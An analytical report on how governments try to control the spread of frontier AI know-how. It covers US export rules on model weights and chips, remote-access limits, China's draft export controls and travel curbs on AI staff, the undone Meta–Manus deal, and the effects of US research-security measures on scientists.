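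In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added model weights to its export control list for the first time. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a new Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The bureau argued that a model's architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but that someone without the weights would need thousands of advanced chips to train their own model. It also pointed out that a single leak could be impossible to contain, because anyone with the file could copy it.

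The rule applied to closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. The bureau chose this measure because computing correlates with performance and developers set a computing budget before they start. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total, while collecting and preparing data didn't. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, as in the earlier estimate for Kimi K2.5, then 25,000 chips would take almost four months to reach the threshold:

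$$\frac{10^{26}}{25{,}000 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times 86{,}400} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

A fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, a model that took $10^{26}$ operations in January 2025 would take about $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ by December 2026. A developer could then match a controlled model with about a seventh of the computing that triggered the control.

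Exporters needed a license to send controlled weights to any country, and the bureau would presume denial for most recipients. The main exception let companies headquartered in the United States or 18 listed places, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, receive the weights without a license if they met certain security conditions. It didn't apply to weights sent to Macau or to the countries in group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China.

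The rule also applied to weights trained abroad on chips that fall under American controls. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese company that has already trained such a model in China. The company would have needed an American license to transfer the weights to another Chinese company, even within China. American officials would probably have struggled to detect such a transfer.

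Cloud computing raised a related problem because a foreign company could rent chips in the United States, train a model on them and take the weights home. In the legal text of its *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the Bureau of Industry and Security told cloud companies to treat requests to help certain foreign-owned customers train controlled models as a warning sign.

### Why open models affected the rules for closed ones

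The bureau exempted published weights entirely. It said that the most advanced open models were then less powerful than closed ones, and that the benefits of letting small companies and independent researchers use open models outweighed the risks. A developer could also fine-tune an open model and keep the result private without bringing it under control, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit of $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The limit was higher if the best open model had taken a lot of computing to train.

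Closed models less capable than the best open one were exempt as well, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. Let $T$ be the number of operations used to train a closed model, and $N$ the number needed to train a model as capable as the best open one. The rule covered the closed model only if

$$T \geq 10^{26} \quad\text{and}\quad T \geq N$$

If someone released an open model trained with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, a closed model trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ would no longer need a license. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened American controls by publishing an open model trained with enough operations.

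But the test compared amounts of computing, which don't always reflect ability. Training Kimi K2.5, for example, took about a seventeenth of the threshold. If the bureau had used that amount for $N$, an inefficient closed model trained with $10^{26}$ operations would have stayed subject to export controls even if Kimi K2.5 was better. The exemption would have helped less as open developers became more efficient. The bureau said it would publish guidance, and developers could rely on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

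The bureau placed no new restrictions on access through apps and programming interfaces. A company in a country that couldn't receive the weights could still buy the model's answers, including answers useful for distillation.

### The 2025 rule applied to four cases

Suppose an American lab has a closed model that meets the threshold and is better than any open one. The table shows when the 2025 rule would have required a license.

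| Case | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The lab copies the weights to a foreign company's server abroad | Yes, unless the company qualifies for the exception | Sending the file is an export |
| A foreign employee of the lab opens the same file in California | No | The rule excluded deemed exports to staff of American companies |
| An engineer remembers the training recipe and moves abroad | No | The rule covered only the values a model learns in training |
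| The lab publishes the weights | No | The regulations don't apply to published technology |

In the first case, a German company could have received the weights in Frankfurt or São Paulo if it met the security conditions. A Brazilian company would have needed a license in either city, but would have been more likely to get one in Frankfurt. The lab could have stored a backup in São Paulo without a license, because the regulations don't treat properly encrypted storage outside the D:5 countries as an export. But running the model there would have required decrypting it, and the license requirement would then probably have applied.

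The exclusion in the second case covered anyone whose employer had its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 listed places. A Chinese citizen working for OpenAI in San Francisco could have opened the file without a license, but would have needed one if they worked for a Chinese company's office in the same city. Without this exclusion, American labs would have had to apply for licenses for many of their own researchers.

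If the employee then took a copy of the file to another country, that would be an ordinary export and probably a theft. Someone willing to steal the weights is unlikely to apply for an export license, so the lab's security matters far more here than the export rule.

The engineer in the third case takes the know-how that is hardest to control. Nobody can memorize a trillion weights, and the rule covered nothing else the engineer might remember. An unpublished recipe developed in the United States is still subject to the regulations, but it would normally be in the EAR99 class because the bureau hasn't listed it. The engineer could usually explain it to new colleagues without a license, unless they worked for a restricted organization or on a restricted use. (The old employer could still sue over trade secrets.)

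American regulations once went further on paper. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a person released technology by using personal knowledge or experience from the United States in work abroad. The current definition, from 2016, lists only inspection and oral or written exchanges. An engineer who steers a new team away from a bad experiment, without saying how the old lab learned to avoid it, probably doesn't release any technology under this definition.

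In the fourth case, the lab could have avoided the control by giving the model to everyone, including the countries the rule was meant to keep it from, but not by sending the weights to a single customer in one of those countries. To count as published, material must also be free for the public to pass on. OPT-175B was released only to researchers who applied, so it might not have counted, though it was far too small for the rule to matter.

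### What governs weights and answers now

The control on weights never took effect in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. On November 19, 2026, a new interim rule removed ECCN 4E091, the provision on foreign-made weights and the exception for trusted companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

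No export-control code now specifically covers the weights of advanced general-purpose models. An American lab can generally send these weights to most countries without a license, but embargoes, the Entity List and the restrictions on certain uses still apply. No standing export rule covers a model's answers as such, either.

However, the government can restrict a particular model without listing it. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had released days earlier. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the letter required Anthropic to get licenses before making the models available to any foreign person anywhere. The letter reportedly relied on the 2018 export control law and the limits on military-intelligence uses. A second letter two weeks later exempted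 some trusted partners. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1 with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions when the article appeared that month.

This went well beyond the 2025 rule, which had not restricted access through interfaces. It was possible because Anthropic runs these models on computers it controls and can refuse requests. No company or government can cut off access to an open model once people have downloaded it. By July, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. National Law Review argues that these models appeal to users partly because no one in the United States can switch them off. If so, cutting off access to closed models may push foreign users towards models that no American agency can control.

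### China's draft controls

China is now considering controls on its own AI technology. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a list of export restrictions, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 outright bans and 26 license requirements across the whole list. The bans on AI technologies would be fairly narrow. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes bans on:

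- models trained on what China classifies as "core data" and offered as services
- high-performance agents for highly sensitive settings, such as defense systems
- AI tools that generate malicious code and evade detection
- certain systems for telling real media from synthetic media.

The license requirement for large models matters more for the spread of know-how. It would apply to models trained on "important data", a broad category of data whose leak could threaten national security, the economy or public safety. The model would also need to have at least 2 trillion weights or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, meets the size threshold. The requirement would cover both weights and source code, and installing a restricted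 model on a server abroad would count as an export.

Like the American rule of 2025, the draft doesn't restrict a model's answers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft doesn't cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A foreign customer could keep using a Chinese model that runs in China, but the developer might need a license to install the same model in Frankfurt. If the developer owned the equipment there, it could qualify for automatic approval.

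The draft also exempts open-source technology and research that is already public, so Kimi K3's published weights would stay available. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover the next large open model, because its weights aren't public until the developer releases them. The government has promised simpler procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licensing. Even an automatic license could give officials notice of a release before anyone can download the weights, which is their last chance to stop it.

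The draft would cover the purchase of a company, which the American weights rule didn't. While the ministries decide on a final list, exporters must register any transfer of the 40 technologies in advance, including transfers that began before the announcement. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer in Shenzhen, says in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) that this includes some licensing deals and changes in who owns or controls the technology. A foreign company that wanted a Chinese startup's know-how might therefore have to register before buying the startup, but it could still hire the engineers one by one.

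### Why governments control chips

The remaining American rules mostly cover chips. The main argument for controlling where chips go is that know-how is less useful without them, and they are physical objects. A chip has to come from one of a few factories, and its owner has to house, power and cool it. Someone who steals a model can also make as many copies as they like, which they can't do with stolen chips.

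A simple model makes the argument clearer. Suppose that a lab's effective computing is

$$E = A \times C$$

where $C$ is the amount of computing it has and $A$ is how efficiently its methods use it. If a new technique doubles $A$, a lab with 100,000 chips gains as much as it would from another 100,000 chips. A lab with 7,000 chips that learns the same technique gains the equivalent of only 7,000 more. Keeping chips away from a rival therefore reduces what the rival can gain from every paper it reads and every engineer it hires.

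China does seem to have much less computing at its largest sites. Epoch AI, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centers and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. A lab using all of Horinger would need methods about 14 times as efficient to match a lab using all of Colossus 2. If both have the same methods and these double in efficiency every eight months, the lab at Horinger would reach any given level later by

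$$8 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{0.07}\right) \approx 31\ \text{months}$$

The best Chinese open-weight models have recently been only about three to seven months behind the best public closed models. The calculation implies a longer lag partly because it compares only two sites, which can't represent two countries, and because no lab devotes a whole site to a single model for years. Epoch AI's figure also leaves out the chips that Chinese companies use abroad, and distillation can improve a model without much extra computing. Still, if a chip shortage limited Chinese labs as strictly as the calculation assumes, their models should be further behind.

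That doesn't mean the shortage has had no effect. Without it, Chinese labs might have been level with American ones or ahead of them.

### Rented computing

Chinese companies have been able to get around the limits on buying chips simply by renting them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Data centers there could let Chinese customers use the chips without shipping them to China. This appeared to be legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said that providing computing capacity wasn't an export.

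The interim rule of November 2026 is meant to end this. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The rule can also cover chips already in place if the data center starts using them for such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must check whether a data center's clients have Chinese owners, and the rule counts access through an intermediary.

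The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 400 trillion operations a second each, those chips would take over ten years to complete a training run of $10^{26}$ operations, but only about seven and a half months to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5.

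The limit applies to the total that a data center, or a group of linked ones, provides to all such customers. A Chinese lab might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centers. That could be enough to run experiments and answer customers' questions, but it would work poorly for training one very large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. The rule will therefore probably restrict the largest training runs more than other uses.

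The remote-access rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, and that Congress hasn't passed it. A court may have to decide whether the bureau can regulate a service that a foreign company performs on chips it already owns. The bureau also maintains that renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies has often been illegal since 2023, despite its earlier guidance. Data centers that already provide significant amounts have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a license if they want to continue.

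### Smuggling and licensed sales

Buyers can also hide a chip's real destination. In 2025, the bureau cited credible reports that Chinese companies were using subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy American chips. Its new rule requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considers the risk of diversion there high. American-owned recipients are exempt if they comply with reporting requirements. The total number of smuggled chips is uncertain because the sales are secret.

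Smuggling weakens chip controls but doesn't make them useless. A rival that wants to train a model with $10^{26}$ operations in four months needs roughly 25,000 chips and the power to run them. Each additional shipment gives inspectors another chance to notice, whereas a thief can get a finished model with one successful theft.

Some chips also reach China with permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review certain sales to China and Macau. Its conditions cap total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume the supplier ships to customers for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its users to prevent unauthorized remote access. The American government can therefore widen or narrow the computing gap by changing what it licenses.

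### Better methods and Chinese chips

Efficiency gains are a stronger objection to chip controls, because they let a lab do more with the chips it already has. At the rate of improvement used above, a training run that needs 25,000 chips today would need only about 3,100 in two years. Chip controls can therefore delay a given capability, but not for long.

The same gains also help the lab that has more chips, so a computing lead can last even as everyone's methods improve. How much this objection matters depends on what the controls are for. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead can benefit somewhat from limiting a rival's chips year after year. If the aim is to keep a dangerous ability, such as help with making biological weapons, from everyone else, the controls would only buy time to prepare defenses before others reach the same level.

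China can also make its own chips. Epoch AI found that Huawei produces far fewer chips than Nvidia and that its best ones are less energy-efficient. China's abundant energy makes inefficient chips easier to tolerate, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. Production is therefore the more serious limit, and American controls on chipmaking equipment are designed to keep production low.

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate American export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*. The warning may deter a bank in Europe, but it is unlikely to deter a Chinese lab that can't buy enough Nvidia chips. If Huawei can eventually make enough good chips, the controls will lose most of their effect on training inside China.

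Until then, a shortage of chips can also slow the growth of know-how, because staff get less practice when their lab can do fewer large training runs. But engineers with few chips also have a strong reason to look for methods that need less computing power. When Chinese labs publish those methods, American labs can use them on many more chips.

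## Limits on researchers' travel and joint work

Rules on files and chips don't stop an engineer from memorizing a training recipe and taking it abroad. A government that wants to prevent this has to limit where people go or whom they work with. China mainly controls which of its own experts can leave, while the United States mainly controls which foreign researchers can come in and which foreign ties publicly funded scientists can have.

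### From travel advice to travel permits

For years, China has restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. AI staff at private companies had more freedom until recently.

In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) relays the officials' concerns that the experts might give away confidential information, or that the United States might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. There was no formal ban. The warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, according to GZERO Media (2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in Zhejiang.

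By May 2026 some people working on AI in China needed approval to travel to any other country, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Government agencies choose people whose work they consider critical to the country, whatever their rank or employer, and notify them of the requirement. Those notified so far include startup founders, researchers and executives. Some engineers previously had to report their trips but did not necessarily need approval.

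The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), also from Bloomberg, reports that since September the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives have needed Beijing's approval too, even for short trips. Officials had notified several people and planned to add more over time.

Both stories rely on unnamed sources, and because the same agency published both, the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Neither reports how many people are affected, which office approves trips or how often it refuses. China's industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

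HK01's *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？* reports that Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, believed China had never before extended such limits to relatives. But Bloomberg reports that families of key people in the state sector already faced similar restrictions. The new step is probably the extension to private companies.

Bloomberg's sources didn't say why families were included, but one reason may be that engineers are less likely to take jobs abroad if their spouses and children can't easily leave China. In 2024 Microsoft offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China a transfer to the United States or one of three other Western countries. Only about a third accepted, according to a Reuters report that HK01 relays. Many senior engineers instead left for Chinese universities and companies, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families.

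### What China's published law allows

China's published exit rules are separate from these permits. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced in July that Premier Li Qiang had signed the decree issuing the rules. They are a regulation of the State Council, China's cabinet, and took effect on September 15. The table summarizes the grounds in Article 4 for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving, based on the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

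| Ground | Who decides | How long the ban lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department or the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years after the person returns |
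| Breaking export control, technology trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No limit given |

The authority that imposes a ban must normally give the person its reasons in writing and explain how to challenge it. It doesn't have to if notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation. That exception could easily cover someone accused of endangering technological security, who might then learn of the ban only at the airport. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, says in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) that officials now define national security so broadly that people could easily lose these protections.

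Lawyers disagree about how much the rules changed. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that the rules create no general system of exit approval. In their reading, officials can't bar people from leaving just because of their job or employer, since the technology ground for doing so requires a violation. In *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), CISTEC, a Japanese organization that specializes in export controls, reads Article 4 as a clear legal basis for stopping people who might threaten national security, even if they haven't broken an export rule.

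The wording of the technology ground supports Song and Guan. However, the exit and entry law, in force since 2013, already lets a State Council department bar anyone who may endanger national security and interests, even without a violation. The travel permits could rest on that provision, although neither Bloomberg story names a legal basis.

Immigration officials say the rules help lawful travelers and won't restrict normal activities, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026). The effect on AI engineers depends largely on which technologies China restricts. If the draft export controls of October 2026 become final, more conduct could count as a violation. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether remote access or even a conversation could transfer controlled technology abroad. They also recommend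 a review before an employee joins a foreign competitor, takes a long-term job overseas or starts joint research there.

China can therefore stop some engineers who would take a remembered recipe abroad, but it still has to identify them before they leave.

### Undoing the sale of Manus

A foreign company can also hire a whole team by buying its employer. Meta tried this with Manus, a startup that makes AI agents. Its founder, Red Xiao, had started the parent company in China in 2022, but by the time of the sale Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore, where most of its staff worked. Meta completed the purchase on December 29, 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion, according to Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell'acquisizione* (2026).

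China first barred two of the founders from leaving the country in March 2026, while regulators reviewed the deal, the Financial Times reported. The new exit rules took effect six months later. On April 27 the office that screens foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it (Cheng, 2026, *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus project*).

The order was a single sentence and gave no reasons. The law firm O'Melveny notes that it referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which suggests that officials were focusing on the Chinese business behind the Singapore registration.

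By June, Meta had reportedly stopped sharing data with Manus and locked its staff out of Meta's internal systems. In August, Manus said it would have to delete some user data from after the sale, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. Manus became independent again on September 1, with its founders still in charge.

Undoing the sale couldn't take back what Meta's engineers had learned. At least five months passed before Meta reportedly cut off the data, and anyone who had studied how Manus built its agents could still remember it. But Meta lost the team, which was probably worth more than what its own staff had learned. Other founders can also see from the case that moving a startup to Singapore may not free them to sell it.

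### The China Initiative

The United States doesn't normally require researchers to get permission to leave the country. In November 2018 the Justice Department instead began the China Initiative, a program to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. In many of its cases against academics, prosecutors accused them of hiding a post or funding in China from their university or an American funding agency, but did not allege that they had stolen secrets.

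MIT Technology Review compiled the known cases under the Justice Department's China Initiative in 2021 and found 77, of which only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. In one prominent case, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the charges a year later. The department ended the program in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, defended the prosecutors but said the program had created a harmful perception of bias.

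The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, began its own investigations in 2018, asking universities about scientists who might have failed to disclose foreign ties. By 2023 the inquiries had covered about 250 scientists, more than 100 of whom had lost their jobs, according to the journal Science.

### How the scrutiny affected research

Far more scientists had worked with colleagues in China than were ever investigated. To find out whether the scrutiny affected them too, Jia, Roberts, Wang and Yang (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared those who had worked with people in China with those who had worked with people in other foreign countries. The method is called difference-in-differences:

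$$D = (\bar y_{C,\text{after}} - \bar y_{C,\text{before}}) - (\bar y_{O,\text{after}} - \bar y_{O,\text{before}})$$

Here $\bar y_C$ is the average output of scientists with Chinese partners and $\bar y_O$ is that of scientists with other foreign partners. Suppose the first group goes from 5 papers a year to 5.1 and the second from 5 to 5.3. Both groups publish more, but $D$ is −0.2 because output grew by 0.2 fewer papers a year among scientists with Chinese partners than in the other group.

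Jia and colleagues found that the scientists with Chinese partners became less productive relative to the others after the investigations began. The decline was clearer when they accounted for the papers' impact. It was also larger in fields that had received more NIH money and worked more with China.

The pandemic could explain some of this, because it disrupted laboratories in China earlier than in most other countries. But fields with more NIH money suffered more, and that is easier to explain by the investigations than by the pandemic.

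*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to résumés and publications and found that ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 2% to 6% less productive as tensions rose. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students also became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral program, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay in the country afterwards. More of them went to other English-speaking countries instead.

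Chinese research suffered as well. In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, Aghion and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese researchers who had written papers with Americans before the China Initiative. After it began, the average quality of their papers and coauthors fell. The effect was stronger for the most productive researchers and in subjects that American scientists dominated. The group as a whole also worked less with Americans and did more basic research.

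Flynn and colleagues, by contrast, found no fall in the average productivity of researchers in China, though they cited American work less. The two results are compatible because Flynn's team counted papers by researchers in general, while Aghion and colleagues measured the quality of work by those who had lost the most.

Jia and colleagues studied life scientists, who depend heavily on federal grants, and the other two studies covered many fields, so none is about AI alone. Losing a grant would matter less to an engineer at OpenAI than to a biologist, but losing a visa could matter just as much. The studies also measure the harm done by the scrutiny but not how many secrets it protected.

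### American rules on visas and grants

The China Initiative is over, but the United States still turns away some Chinese students and researchers. Under a presidential proclamation from May 2020, consular officers refuse student and exchange visas for graduate study or research to Chinese citizens with ties to an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which uses civilian research for military purposes. These ties can include having studied or worked at the institution or received its funding. Undergraduates are exempt, as are people in fields that wouldn't help the strategy, but AI is unlikely to be one of those fields.

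The government doesn't publish a list of these institutions, so applicants can't be sure beforehand whether the rule covers them. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the rule could block 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who would otherwise begin graduate programs in science and technology each year. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports that the Carnegie China study of AI talent lists barriers to entering the United States and better jobs in China among the probable reasons more Chinese graduates now stay at home.

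The rule may also discourage students it doesn't cover. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. But some students may be staying because they have better options in China.

Researchers already in the United States must disclose their foreign posts and funding when they apply for federal research money, and the funding agency can refuse or withdraw a grant if they leave something out. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 required universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money to run security programs that include oversight of foreign travel. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars participants in what it calls malign foreign talent recruitment programs from receiving federal research awards.

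These rules apply mostly to universities, whose researchers intend to publish most of what they learn. Frontier labs pay for their own research, so a lab engineer who never applies for a federal grant doesn't have to make these disclosures. The disclosure rules therefore largely don't cover the most valuable unpublished know-how, though the rules on deemed exports can still apply.

### The NeurIPS dispute

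American sanctions law also affects conferences, because an organizer based in the United States must follow it even for meetings abroad. The Treasury Department keeps a list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), with whom Americans can't do business. According to NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, the ban covers peer review, editing and publishing.

On March 23, 2026, NeurIPS published a handbook for its December conference that linked to a sanctions search tool, which also covered other lists. Authors who searched for the Chinese companies Huawei or Megvii would have found them and concluded that NeurIPS would reject their papers. But those companies were on a list that restricts investment and doesn't prevent anyone from reviewing their research.

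Chinese scientific societies reacted within days. On March 25 the China Computer Federation called on researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026). The federation also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences. The next day, the Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott.

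On March 27 NeurIPS apologized and changed the link, as reported in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond what the law required. The China Computer Federation accepted the explanation, according to Dagens' *China boycotts US AI conference*.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, announced on the day of the apology that it would stop paying for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026, and it did not reverse the decision afterwards. According to CAST's *Statement* (2026), researchers also can't list papers from the conference among their main achievements when they apply for CAST funding. Chinese societies can still assess the papers on their merits, and scholars with other funding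 can still attend.

The effect may extend beyond these terms. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier NeurIPS reviews told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers for fear it would look politically incorrect and harm their careers. CAST and other national bodies had also asked the organizers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive. The deadline for papers was in May, well after the correction, so anyone who stayed away had reasons other than the original restriction.

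Governments can also loosen such rules. In 2004 the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get its permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, including Iran and Cuba. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born scientist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should say whether it had asked for an exemption from the sanctions.

### Whether the limits are worth the cost

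Limits on researchers' travel and joint work can protect know-how that no export rule describes. At the rate of improvement cited in RAND's report, keeping a lab's best methods from a rival for eight more months would leave the rival needing about twice as much computing as the lab. Travel limits may also prevent accidental leaks by keeping engineers away from conferences, where RAND's experts worried that people might say too much.

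But limits on engineers' travel protect know-how only if rivals don't get it another way. Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, often with a report on how they trained them, so keeping their engineers at home protects only what the labs leave out.

The limits can also drive people away. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may have to choose earlier in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. In an invented example, 5 of every 100 engineers normally leave after graduating and 10 leave later, when they know their employers' secrets. If travel limits stopped all the later departures but raised the number leaving after graduation to 20, China would lose 20 engineers instead of 15, though none would take secrets with them. China could still benefit if the secrets are valuable enough, but it would be worse off if many of the 20 would have founded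 companies there.

Engineers already working abroad may hesitate to return to China for the same reason. Several Chinese companies have recruited leading researchers from Google and OpenAI, who now have to consider whether they could leave again. Meanwhile, China has been trying to attract talent, and in October 2025 it introduced a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers.

The most obvious harm to the United States is the loss of the people it turns away. Most Chinese researchers who come for a doctorate stay long term, so a visa refusal usually means one fewer future resident. People with ties to military research may be more likely to return to China, which strengthens the case for refusing them in particular. But a student's old university doesn't reliably predict what the student will do, and someone who hasn't arrived yet knows no American secrets. A narrow limit on the few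 people who hold important unpublished know-how is easier to justify than a broad one on everyone from certain institutions.

American companies can also lose staff when governments restrict the technology those staff can use. Export controls limited the advanced technology that Microsoft's engineers in China could work with, and the company at one point considered closing its research lab there, according to a Reuters report relayed by HK01. The senior engineers who moved to Chinese employers took their experience with them.

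Both countries also learn less about each other's progress when their researchers stop meeting. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A visiting speaker gives away some information but also hears what the hosts are working on and which problems they find hard. With fewer visits and shared projects, surprises like DeepSeek's V3 will probably become more common. A government that overestimates its lead may misjudge how well its controls are working.
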